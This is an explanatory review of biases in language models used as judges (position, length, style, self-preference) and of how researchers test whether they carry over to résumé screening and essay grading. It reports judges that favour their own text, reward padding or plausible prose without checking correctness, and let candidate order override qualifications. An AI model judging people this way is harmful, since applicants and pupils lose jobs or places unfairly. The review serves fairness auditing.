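# Do the known biases of language models as judges carry over when they assess people?

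## Language models as judges and the biases first found in them

A judge model is a language model used to score, compare or rank texts. The practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It became common as a way to grade chatbots, and researchers documented several biases in those judges. Models of the same kind have since come into use for screening job applications, scoring interviews and grading essays.

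To use a language model as a judge, a developer writes a prompt that contains instructions, the text to assess and a format for the verdict. The model replies, normally with a short explanation followed by a number or a letter, and an ordinary program extracts and stores the verdict. The developer doesn't have to train the model for the task and can change the criteria by editing the prompt.

Developers turned to this method in 2023 because they had no good way to tell which of two chatbots was better. The standard tests of the time, such as the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, had short answers that a program could check, but users often strongly preferred chatbots that scored no better on these tests. Human ratings capture that preference, but they are slow and expensive to collect, according to *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post from LMSYS, the group that ran a public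 chatbot ranking. A judge model costs much less. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and put the price of human annotation at $5,000 to $7,500.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) provided some evidence that language models' verdicts were good. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions ranging from travel writing to mathematics. They then collected answers from six models and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on pairs of answers. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with these raters on 85% of pairs, and the raters agreed with one another on 81%.

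Agreement in the same data is lower when ties are counted. GPT-4 and a human agree 66% of the time and two humans agree 63% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. Newer judges have not improved much on this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 of them on MT-Bench, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their chance-corrected agreement with the human votes was 0.38 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These judges do match the level of agreement between humans, but that is a fairly low standard on open-ended questions, where humans often disagree with each other.

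### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In single scoring, the judge sees one candidate at a time and gives a score. A minimal prompt might run:

```
Rate the answer below from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance and depth.
Explain your rating in one sentence, then give the number.
```

In side-by-side comparison, the judge sees two or more candidates together and picks or ranks them. With two, the prompt looks like this:

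```
Below are a question and two answers, A and B. Which answer is better?
Explain briefly, then reply "A", "B" or "tie".
```

Ranking a list is the same idea stretched to a whole batch:

```
Below are a question and eight answers, numbered 1 to 8.
List the numbers in order, from the best answer to the worst.
```

Each format has its own weakness. Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss small differences and may shift when the developer changes the judge model. Comparing pairs is often steadier. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) had models assess recorded speech and found comparing pairs consistently more reliable than single scoring. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Two hundred candidates make 19,900 pairs, or 39,800 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Judging all the candidates in one list takes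 only one request, but Brocai and Becker (2026) point out in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that with more positions to fill, order can distort the result in ways that an analysis of pairs does not cover.

### The four biases

Zheng and colleagues described three of the biases below and came across a hint of the fourth. Their figures are out of date, since other models have replaced GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, but they show what people were worried about.

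Position bias is a change in a judge's verdict caused only by the order of the options. To provoke it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced two answers of nearly the same quality, and showed each judge the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%, although the prompt had told all three to disregard the order. When GPT-4's verdicts were inconsistent, it mostly chose whichever answer came first.

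By 2026, judges differed widely in how strongly they favored one slot over the other. Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far its rate of choosing the first slot was from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that Qwen chose one of the slots about 69% of the time. Newer and larger models tended to do better, though the difference for GPT-5.4 was still 0.083.

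Apparently, one cannot look up a model's position bias in such a table. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a mild bias of 0.041 in the table, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs of machine-written summaries on which the same model's verdict depended on the order. It chose the second slot both times on 794 of those pairs and the first slot both times on one. On the same material, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent pairs and leaned much less towards one slot.

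The layout of the prompt also affects verdicts. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, asked four judges to compare summaries of news articles. When the judge had to pick a winner, 24% to 53% of verdicts changed when the summaries were swapped, depending on the judge and on whether the article came before or after the summaries. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs. With the article last, it leaned towards the second summary. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Long documents can make verdicts less consistent. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports a 78.7% rate of contradictory verdicts for GPT-4o-mini on one set of long texts.

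Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is the tendency to rate longer text higher than its content justifies. In a crude early test, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list items without adding information, and put the reworded items before the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the longer version higher in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two.

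Recent results disagree about how strong length bias still is. In the news-summary study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge reached a decision, though the average gap was only 13 or 14 words. When they held all the summaries to a fixed length budget, the gap shrank to about one word, and the longer summary still won 57%. Some of the wins in that 74% may be deserved, since a longer summary can cover more of the article, but the study has no human ratings to show how many. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias on MT-Bench. For all 21 judges, the correlation between extra length and winning was below 0.011, compared with roughly 0.25 for the news summaries before their length was controlled. They tried only one set of instructions and warn against concluding that length bias is gone.

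Two further experiments suggest that the warning is right. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested five judges that read images as well as text. They padded answers with filler that left the meaning unchanged and showed the short and padded versions in both orders. The judges were even more vulnerable to padding than to position. When human raters had called two spoken answers a tie, every audio model that Manakul and colleagues tested tended to favour the longer one. Perhaps length affects judgements mainly when two answers differ little in other ways. That would fit the strong effect among close competitors and the faint one on MT-Bench, where the answers come from models of very different ability, but none of these studies tested the explanation directly.

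Style bias is a change in score caused by a manner of expression that is not part of the job requirements or rubric. A hint of it came in 2023 from a side experiment in which Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on example conversations. Training on about 3,000 selected conversations raised the model's GPT-4 rating from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on a far larger set gave an MMLU score about ten points higher, at 47.1, but a GPT-4 rating only 0.05 higher, at 6.00. This second comparison is more informative, because part of the first rise in rating must reflect real usefulness, since a base model without such training barely answers questions.

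The nearest recent evidence comes from a different part of *MM-JudgeBias*, where Lee, Park and Im deleted the question and blanked out the picture, leaving the judge with only the answer to assess. A sound judge should then lower its score. They measured the share of the available points that the judge took away. For example, a fall from 9 to 3 on a scale of 1 to 10 removes six of the eight available points, or 0.75. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.99. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.20, so it still gave the answers most of their original marks, though it could not check whether they were correct. The mean over all the judge settings was 0.55.

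The test does not isolate tone or word choice, and the scoring form is partly responsible for the high marks. When the researchers let GPT-5 mini reply "N/A", it did so in 87% of these cases. The experiment does show that plausible prose can earn a high mark by itself when the form requires a number.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it generated over text of equal quality from another source. It differs from a general preference for AI-written text, which favours any model's writing over a human's. Zheng and colleagues, who called self-preference "self-enhancement bias", found in 2023 that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data could not settle whether the bias existed.

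A good model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Lee and colleagues report that their judges tended to give their own outputs higher marks, but average marks cannot show whether the cause was bias or better answers. Yang and colleagues compared only answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other, and still found pronounced self-preference in several of the strongest models among the 20 they studied.

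In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raise the most serious objection to the earlier studies of self-preference. They argue that a judge that got a question wrong will often be uncertain which answer is right, and may then vote for its own wrong answer more or less at random. To correct for this, they replaced the judge's answer with an equally wrong one from another model, and counted as self-preference only the additional votes that the judge's own answer had received. On average, the votes this excluded made up 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier studies had measured, and half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant effect.

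The self-preference that remained after their correction varied between models. Among Qwen 2.5 models on one set of open-ended questions, it was about zero for the smallest model and 12 percentage points for the largest. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that greater ability does not make a model fair when it judges its own work. But Zarei and colleagues found no overall self-preference in the one judge that had also written some of the summaries. The bias seems real in some models, though much smaller than its reputation suggests.

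### When the text belongs to a person

A chatbot is tested on the quality of its answers, so a model that writes better answers than another is the better model for that purpose. A cover letter, however, is evidence of whether the applicant can do the job, and an essay is evidence of what a pupil has learned. A judge model can therefore assess either text correctly and still misjudge the person who wrote it.

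The criteria also differ. The MT-Bench prompt lists general qualities such as helpfulness and depth, whereas an essay comes with a rubric and a vacancy with a job description. More specific criteria may help. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a reference solution, its failures in grading mathematics fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20. A rubric provides less guidance than a worked solution, though, because it describes what to look for but doesn't give the answer. The criteria also help determine what counts as a bias. For example, it is reasonable to favour applicants with polished prose when hiring a copywriter, but not when hiring a welder.

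People who rank chatbots need not worry much about errors on close calls, as Brocai and Becker explain. In the standard model for turning comparisons into a ranking, each text has a strength θ, and text *i* beats text *j* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). If the two strengths are almost equal, this probability is close to one half, and a reversed verdict hardly changes the overall ranking. Manakul and colleagues similarly say that length bias mostly affects close pairs and favors no particular system, so the order of the systems stays the same.

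Neither argument is very reassuring when a model assesses applicants. If two finalists for one job are nearly equal, a small bias can decide who gets it. A chatbot's rank is an average over many questions, but a model may judge an applicant only once, on one document. The stakes are also higher for applicants than for chatbots, since an applicant who loses a comparison may miss out on a job or a place at university.

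A bias carries over if it was first measured on model outputs and reappears when the judge assesses people. It may be about as strong as before, or it may weaken, for instance because a rubric gives the judge clearer criteria. It may also reverse, so that a judge that rewarded length in chatbot answers penalizes it in essays. Or a new bias may appear that had no counterpart among chatbots, because the text now comes from a person with a first language, an education and perhaps an AI writing tool.

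Some of the four biases may carry over to assessing people while others do not, and the format of the assessment can matter as much as the model. An employer can keep the order of candidates within a prompt from affecting the verdict by having each application scored separately, but this does not address biases related to length, style or self-preference.

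## How to tell a bias from a correct judgement

A judge model that gives the longer of two cover letters a higher score may be right, because the longer letter may describe more relevant experience. A more polished letter may also deserve a higher score, because someone who writes clearly may think clearly. To call the higher score a bias, a researcher has to show that it came from something the assessment should ignore, and what it should ignore depends on what it is meant to measure.

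In educational testing, the knowledge or skill that a test should measure is called the "construct". Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, used the term "construct-irrelevant variance" for consistent differences in scores that come from something else. It can make a test too hard for some people. If a test of subject knowledge demands a lot of reading, poor readers score below what they know. It can also make a test too easy, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. By the same logic, if a job involves no writing, a résumé screener that rewards polished prose gives an unfair advantage to applicants with an AI writing tool.

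A feature can be relevant in one test and irrelevant in another. Spelling and vocabulary belong in a language exam, but not in the test studied in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026). That test is meant to measure skills such as collaboration. Students read about a situation, such as a quarrel in a group project, and write what they would do.

People can reasonably disagree about what is irrelevant. In Messick's example, one examiner may treat the ability to communicate mathematical ideas as a distraction from mathematical knowledge, while another may treat it as part of mathematical competence. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* when they tested whether judges favour applicants who mention AI in a résumé. They concede that some of this preference may be a fair inference about skills if the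 job involves AI. The preference is harder to defend for a job such as chef, where AI skills matter less.

### Three standards and their weaknesses

Researchers mostly use three standards for a correct verdict. It should stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes, it should match human raters' verdicts, and it should predict how well the person later performs.

The invariance standard is the easiest to apply, because nobody has to know which applicant is better. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways. One version was a plain list of bullet points. The others added redundant wording, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the prose with AI or imitated the garbled layout that file conversion can produce. Six small open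 models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers used the scores to work out which candidate in each pair would win. Depending on the model, 28% to 46% of these outcomes changed when the presentation changed, counting ties that became wins.

A judge that gave every applicant seven out of ten would pass every invariance test but be useless for choosing between them. Chen and Xiao also tested BM25, an old keyword-matching formula. Only 4% of its outcomes changed, but it ranked the stronger candidate higher in just 49% of pairs. A changed verdict may also correct an error in the original one, so a change is not necessarily a mistake.

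An invariance test therefore needs to be paired with a second test, of whether the judge responds to things that do matter. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built one by taking a résumé that met a job's requirements and adding or removing one to three qualifications, so that they knew which version was better. GPT-5 picked the better résumé in 83% to 90% of pairs that differed by one qualification, depending on which model had written the résumés, and in 98% or 99% of pairs that differed by three. For most of the models tested, most errors were refusals to choose. Many models did worse on pairs of equally qualified candidates, where refusing to choose was the correct answer. On adapted real résumés from an online forum, accuracy in picking the better candidate fell by nine percentage points on average, so the constructed test is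 probably too easy.

Agreement with human raters is the usual standard for chatbot judges, but it is a shakier one for hiring. As Castleman and colleagues point out, human recruiters also make wrong and biased decisions. Spelling shows the problem well. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which trained human raters scored texts with and without spelling errors very differently. Their own scoring system, which combines language models with a conventional statistical formula, hardly changed its scores until they had altered more than 30% of the characters. If spelling is irrelevant to the test, the system should disagree with those raters, and a researcher who treated human scores as the truth would count its fairness as error. (Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test.)

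Some researchers use a panel of other models instead of human raters. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference by subtracting the combined verdict of several strong models from the score a judge gives its own text. This costs less than using human raters and removes some of the effect of quality. But if all the models give higher scores to a certain kind of prose, the subtraction cancels out that shared bias and the measurement misses it.

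Later performance comes closest to what an employer wants to know, but the employer observes it only for the people it hires. If everyone hired scored between 85 and 95 in screening, the scores may be of little use in predicting which of them did best, even if a score of 40 would have predicted failure. Psychologists adjust their estimates of how well scores predict performance upwards to allow for this missing range. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* argues that they have systematically adjusted too far, and concludes that selection methods predict performance considerably less well than psychologists had thought.

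The performance data may also be tainted. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from a professional society of workplace psychologists, describes a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions more highly. Psychologists call this criterion contamination. The same could easily happen if managers can see the score a judge model gave each new recruit. Messick accepted that researchers must sometimes do without performance data, for instance when samples are small or the ratings unreliable, and thought they should then rely more on other evidence.

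### The matched-pair experiment

A matched-pair experiment, also called a correspondence experiment, applies the invariance standard. Economists developed it to detect discrimination by employers. They sent out applications that differed only in a detail such as the name, and counted the replies.

With a judge model, the researcher starts with a set of résumés, makes a copy of each and changes one feature in the copy. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, inserted a single line at the top, such as "Gender: Female" or a name. The researcher then checks that nothing else has changed. Chen and Xiao used a program that rejected any rewritten résumé with a missing fact or a new skill, and it threw out 5 of 510. Next, the judge scores all the versions with the same prompt. The estimated effect is the average difference:

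```
effect = average of (score of changed version − score of matching version)
```

The result of a bias test depends on which version of a CV is used for comparison. Ul Haq and colleagues tested Laya, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. Adding any line to a CV, even one that said the applicant was male or white, tended to lower its ranking by one or two places. Comparing a CV labelled "Female" with the unlabelled original would therefore have suggested a penalty for women when most of the drop came from the extra line, so the fair comparison is with the same CV labelled "Male".

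Style is harder to isolate than a name, because rewriting a text changes many things at once. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) had models write new summaries for real résumés and left the rest of each résumé unchanged. It asked for summaries of 30 to 80 words, so that length would not explain the result, and didn't tell the judge who had written each one. That last precaution matters because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

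### Swapping the order and averaging

Position bias can distort a matched-pair experiment if the judge compares the two résumés side by side. Mao and colleagues therefore showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities it gave each résumé. They declared a tie if the averages were less than 0.002 apart.

Suppose a judge gives résumé A a probability of 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when A comes second. It has chosen the first résumé both times, so its two verdicts contradict each other. But A averages 0.55 and B averages 0.45, so the judge slightly prefers A apart from its position bias. If A had received 0.70 in first place and 0.30 in second, both résumés would average 0.50 and the pair would be tied.

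Some models don't provide their probabilities. With those models, the researcher has only two verdicts to average, and a contradictory pair counts as a tie. To avoid doubling the number of requests, Xu and colleagues instead randomised the order, which balances out position bias over thousands of pairs. That is good enough for estimating an average, but if an employer used the same method, each individual verdict would still be exposed to position bias.

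### Two formulas for self-preference

Once the experiment has produced verdicts, the researcher needs a way to measure bias in them. Xu and colleagues found that most of the models they tested preferred their own résumé summaries to human ones. To measure bias, they adapted two formulas from research on fairness between groups such as men and women, replacing gender with the source of the text.

The first, called statistical parity, is the difference in selection rates by source:

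```
P(selected | judge's own text) − P(selected | other text)
```

The vertical bar means "given that". If a judge compares its own text with a human's in 100 pairs and picks its own in 80, the selection rates are 0.80 and 0.20, and the bias is 0.60, or 60 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues warn that this figure mixes bias with the quality of the writing. Their other formula, called equal opportunity, therefore looks only at texts that deserved to win:

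```
P(selected | judge's own text, better text of the pair)
− P(selected | other text, better text of the pair)
```

Eighteen people each compared 30 pairs of texts, without knowing the source, to decide which text was better. The table uses invented numbers to show how the human verdicts could change the answer in the example. In every row, the judge picks its own text 80 times out of 100.

| Pairs in which raters prefer the judge's text | Of these, judge agrees | Pairs in which raters prefer the human's text | Of these, judge agrees | Bias given quality |
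|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 (0.90) | 50 | 15 (0.30) | 0.60 |
| 80 | 72 (0.90) | 20 | 12 (0.60) | 0.30 |
| 80 | 80 (1.00) | 20 | 20 (1.00) | 0.00 |

If the raters are evenly split, quality explains none of the judge's preference, and the bias is still 60 points. If the raters also preferred the judge's text in 80 pairs, the bias falls to 30 points in the middle row, and to zero if the judge and raters agree on every pair.

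In the middle row, the judge disagreed with the raters in 16 of 100 comparisons, eight times in favour of its own text and eight times against it. Roytburg and colleagues define bias as the rate at which a judge picks its own text minus the rate at which that text is really better, which here is 0.80 − 0.80, or zero. They split this difference into "unearned credit" (wins the judge's text did not deserve) and "unrecognized merit" (wins it deserved but did not get). Here each is 8 out of 100, so they cancel out.

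Both calculations are correct. Applicants who wrote the better text themselves lose 40% of the time, while those whose better text came from the judge's model lose only 10% of the time, so applicants have good reason to object to the 30-point gap. But the gap is weaker evidence that the judge favours its own writing. When human texts are seldom the better ones, they are probably better by only a small margin, and a judge that merely makes mistakes on close calls would get more of those pairs wrong.

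Both summaries in a pair describe the same person, so whether a difference in quality justifies preferring one depends on the job. The formula that allows for quality is right for a copywriting job, but for a welding job the raw 60 points is a closer measure of the harm done.

### Regression controls

Small samples of human ratings give vague answers. In one comparison between two models' summaries, Xu and colleagues estimated a bias of 13 points from their human ratings, with a 95% confidence interval from −22 to 47. They therefore also used regression, which estimates how much of the judge's preference measurable features of the text can explain. For pairs that contain one text by the judge, the model is:

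```
log(odds that the judge picks its own text)
    = β + γ₁ × (difference in feature 1) + γ₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …
```

The features include word count, the share of long words, emotional tone and the use of pronouns, along with two measures of how closely the summary matches the rest of the résumé. Anything that the two texts share, such as the candidate's experience, drops out because the equation contains only differences. The coefficient β is the preference that remains when the two texts have equal values on every measured feature. To turn it back into percentage points, Xu and colleagues compute:

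```
bias = e^β / (1 + e^β) − 1 / (1 + e^β)
```

In the example of 80 wins in 100, the odds are 4 to 1. With no features in the equation, β is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, and the bias is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, or 60 points. If adding the features lowered β to 0.70, the bias would fall to 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34, or 34 points.

The equation can adjust only for measured features. Word counts and pronouns are crude measures of clarity, so β may still include some real quality, which would then be mistaken for bias. Adjusting can also hide bias. If a judge favours its own text because it prefers long words and uses many of them, adjusting for long words removes part of the bias that the researcher wanted to measure. A regression estimate is most convincing when human ratings agree with it.

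### Bias, noise and effects that matter

Many language models give the same résumé different scores on different runs. This variation is noise, which has no consistent direction, whereas a bias shifts scores in the same direction each time. Averaging several runs reduces the noise but leaves the bias unchanged. If the random errors in different runs are independent, averaging seven runs divides the noise by about 2.6, the square root of seven.

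An auditor who scores each version of a CV only once can mistake noise for discrimination. Ul Haq and colleagues measured this noise by having two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, score 572 unchanged CVs seven times. For each of 11 jobs, they shortlisted the five CVs with the highest average scores. A single run left out an average of 30% of that shortlist with Luna and 18% with Sol, partly because of ties at the cut-off.

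Adding a line about gender, ethnicity or origin to the CVs, or a name that suggested one of these, displaced between 24.5% and 50% of the CVs on Luna's original shortlists. Those figures alone don't establish severe discrimination, because rerunning the model on unchanged CVs had displaced 30%, and "Gender: Male" and "Gender: Female" each displaced 37%.

Another check is to measure reliability before looking for bias. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) does this for résumé screening with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from differences between résumés, and falls when repeated runs disagree. A model with a high value can still produce an unstable shortlist. Luna scored 0.94 in the tests by Ul Haq and colleagues but changed almost a third of its shortlist, because small changes in score are enough to reorder applicants near the cut-off.

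The changed verdicts that Chen and Xiao report are harder to classify. If polishing the prose raises some candidates and lowers others, the average effect may be zero even though many decisions change. The judge would then be sensitive to presentation without favouring polished prose. A bias towards polished prose would need a consistent direction, and a count of changed verdicts doesn't show direction.

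Finally, an effect can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, and still be tiny. Ul Haq and colleagues found several such effects in JEV, another model that outputs probabilities without writing text. JEV is so consistent between runs that even very small differences stood out. The largest effect was 0.37 points on a 100-point scale. Adding names or labels displaced at most 8.2% of the CVs on its shortlist, compared with 2.9% for reruns, a difference of about three CVs on a shortlist of 55. Luna and Sol showed no significant effects on scores, but the researchers caution that this doesn't prove they are fair. Luna's noise was about eight times JEV's and could have hidden effects as small as those found in JEV.

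Researchers who test many groups and models at once also have to allow for chance results, since about one test in 20 will look significant at the usual threshold even when there is no real difference. Ul Haq and colleagues used a correction that tolerates a small share of false alarms. *Fairness Is Not Enough* rejects that correction as too lenient for an accusation of bias.

Whether a small effect matters depends on how the employer or school uses the score. When Walsh and Ivan added a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental to students' answers, the average score rose from 3.11 to 3.28 on a scale of 1 to 5. The rise was statistically significant, but it hardly matters for a test used mainly for feedback. If a school rejected everyone below a fixed mark, the same sentence could change the outcome for students just below it.

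## The order in which candidates are shown

Position bias carries over from chatbot answers to job applications. Models that choose between applicants tend to favour whoever appears in a particular position in the prompt, though which position depends on the model and apparently on how good the applicants are. Results from 2026 disagree on whether this makes better applicants lose.

### The first of two CVs

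In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to pick the better of two CVs for a job. Language models had written the CVs and the job descriptions, with ten descriptions for each of 70 professions. One CV in each pair carried a male name and the other a female name. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again in a fresh session. There were 30,800 requests in total, of which about 0.4% gave no usable answer.

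The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. CVs listed first were no better on average than those listed second, so an unbiased model would have chosen the first about 50% of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first candidate, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second. Rozado cites an earlier finding by Puutio and Lin (2025) that ChatGPT favoured the first résumé it processed.

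Labels had a smaller effect. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", A won 52.3% of the time. Twelve models significantly preferred A and two preferred B. When Rozado alternated the labels between the sexes, men and women won equally often. Without that step, an auditor might have reported a slight preference for men.

When the names were visible, the preference reversed, and female-named candidates won 56.9% of the time. Their lead was significant in every model. It appeared in all 70 professions, although for carpenters it could have been chance. Adding a line that stated the candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. The lead tended to be larger in professions that employ more women.

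This gap almost vanished when the models scored each CV on its own. *The Strange Behavior of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025), an earlier summary of the experiment, gives average scores of 8.65 out of 10 for female-named CVs and 8.61 for male-named ones. No model showed a significant difference.

Scoring CVs one at a time may partly hide the preference rather than remove it. A model can give two similar CVs the same score, but when it has to choose one, even a slight preference for a name or a place in the order can decide the result. Rozado's CVs were closely matched, which makes such preferences easier to see. Rozado concedes this but points out that employers' final shortlists are often closely matched too.

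A second experiment suggests that the models were not simply naming whoever came first. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations. When the choice brought a benefit, such as a promotion or a university place, the person listed first won 57.2% of the time. When the choice brought a harm, such as a layoff or an eviction, the order effect was much weaker or absent.

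### Strong applicants and weak ones

Which position a model favours may depend on the quality of the applicants. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write résumés at four levels of quality for four professions. They then gave three small models pairs of résumés from the same level, showing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often each model chose the first résumé.

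| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favoured the first of two excellent résumés and the second of two weak ones, but they switched at different levels of résumé quality. The figures are extreme partly because Yin and colleagues chose pairs in which neither résumé consistently beat the other. They apply to close calls, which may be a small share of an employer's decisions.

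With three résumés in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini picked the middle one more than 80% of the time at every quality level except the best. Names also affected the choice. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, although the researchers had picked common names they expected to be neutral.

These models are old. Yin and colleagues also tested a larger one, Claude Sonnet 4, but on paint colours for a child's room instead of résumés. It showed the same pattern, choosing the first colour 91% of the time when both colours suited the room and 2% of the time when both were close to black.

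Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with a standard it learned in training. It may then exaggerate the first option's merits if that option is above the standard, or its faults if it is below. They admit that this doesn't explain the preference for the middle option of three.

A model's position bias on other material is a poor guide to its bias on CVs. GPT-4o-mini was among the models that favoured the first CV in Rozado's hiring experiment. In *BayesJudge*, where it compared machine-written summaries, its verdict depended on the order in 329 pairs, and in 273 of those it chose whichever summary came second. The difference in quality between the two sets of texts could explain the reversal, but the task and the prompt also differed.

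### Does order only break ties?

If two applicants are equally good, preferring the first is arbitrary but doesn't hurt the employer. An order effect is more serious if it makes the better applicant lose. To separate the two cases, Yin and colleagues used the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. At temperature 0, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. At temperature 1, it samples answers in proportion to their probability, so repeated requests can reveal a weak preference.

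They distinguish three possibilities, always showing both orders equally often:

- A preference for *b* over *a* is robust if *b* wins in both orders at temperature 0 and wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- The preference is fragile if the winner at temperature 0 depends on the order, so that each wins half the time, but *b* wins more than half the time at temperature 1.
- The model is indifferent if each wins half the time at both temperatures.

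Their example of a fragile preference gives candidate *a* a value of 5 and candidate *b* a value of 5.1, with a bonus of 0.2 for whoever comes first. At temperature 0, the first candidate wins in either order:

```
a first:  5.0 + 0.2 = 5.2, against 5.1 for b, so a wins
b first:  5.1 + 0.2 = 5.3, against 5.0 for a, so b wins
```

They imitate temperature 1 by adding a random number, drawn uniformly from −0.4 to 0.4, to the first candidate's value. When *a* is first, it leads by 0.1, so it wins if the random number is above −0.1, which has a probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. When *b* is first, it leads by 0.3, so it wins if the number is above −0.3, which has a probability of 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Averaged over both orders, *b* wins (0.375 + 0.875)/2 = 62.5% of the time.

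Apart from order, the model favored *b*, but at temperature 0 the weaker candidate won whenever it came first. This can happen only if the bonus is larger than the difference between the candidates. If *b* were worth 5.3, it would win from either place. The effect of order in practice therefore depends on how large the bonus is compared with real differences between applicants.

Yin and colleagues looked for hidden preferences by running 600 comparisons for each of 12 combinations of model and résumé quality. In five combinations, the model significantly preferred one of the two résumés. The clearest case was Llama 3 8B, which chose one mediocre résumé over another 66% of the time. The other seven may have been genuine ties. These results show that order can override a model's own preference, but the résumé it preferred may not have been the better one.

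Résumés with a known difference in qualifications provide a stronger test. Castleman and colleagues randomised the order of theirs, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate in 96% of pairs on average. The model would have made many more mistakes if order had often overturned such differences, so position seems to have a small effect compared with a clear difference in qualifications.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, got a much less reassuring result with four open-weight models. They built résumés in the same way, for 14 jobs in India, and let the models declare a tie. All four models chose the stronger résumé significantly more often when it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first.

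The stronger résumé often failed to win when it was shown first but would have won if shown second. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker résumé was more likely to win when the stronger one came first, but that doesn't follow, because some of the verdicts the stronger résumé didn't win may have been ties. In lists of four, the strongest résumé also did best in last place and worse the nearer it was to the top. Some of the intended differences in strength may have been debatable, since experts agreed with the intended ranking in only about 80% of their judgements.

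Some newer models show a much smaller effect. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models ranked groups of four applicants of varying quality for jobs, loans or emergency treatment. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places on average, or about one place in every nine lists. That was about twice the largest effect of race in the study, though the difference between the two could be due to chance.

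When four applications were identical except for a name, a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models always declared a tie. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that seven of nine models called at least 94% of résumé pairs a tie when ties were an option, but that models overwhelmingly chose the first résumé when they had to pick a winner. The forced choices also produced an impact ratio of 0.39 in a comparison with Anglo applicants, which would normally suggest severe discrimination. The apparent discrimination disappeared when the models could declare ties.

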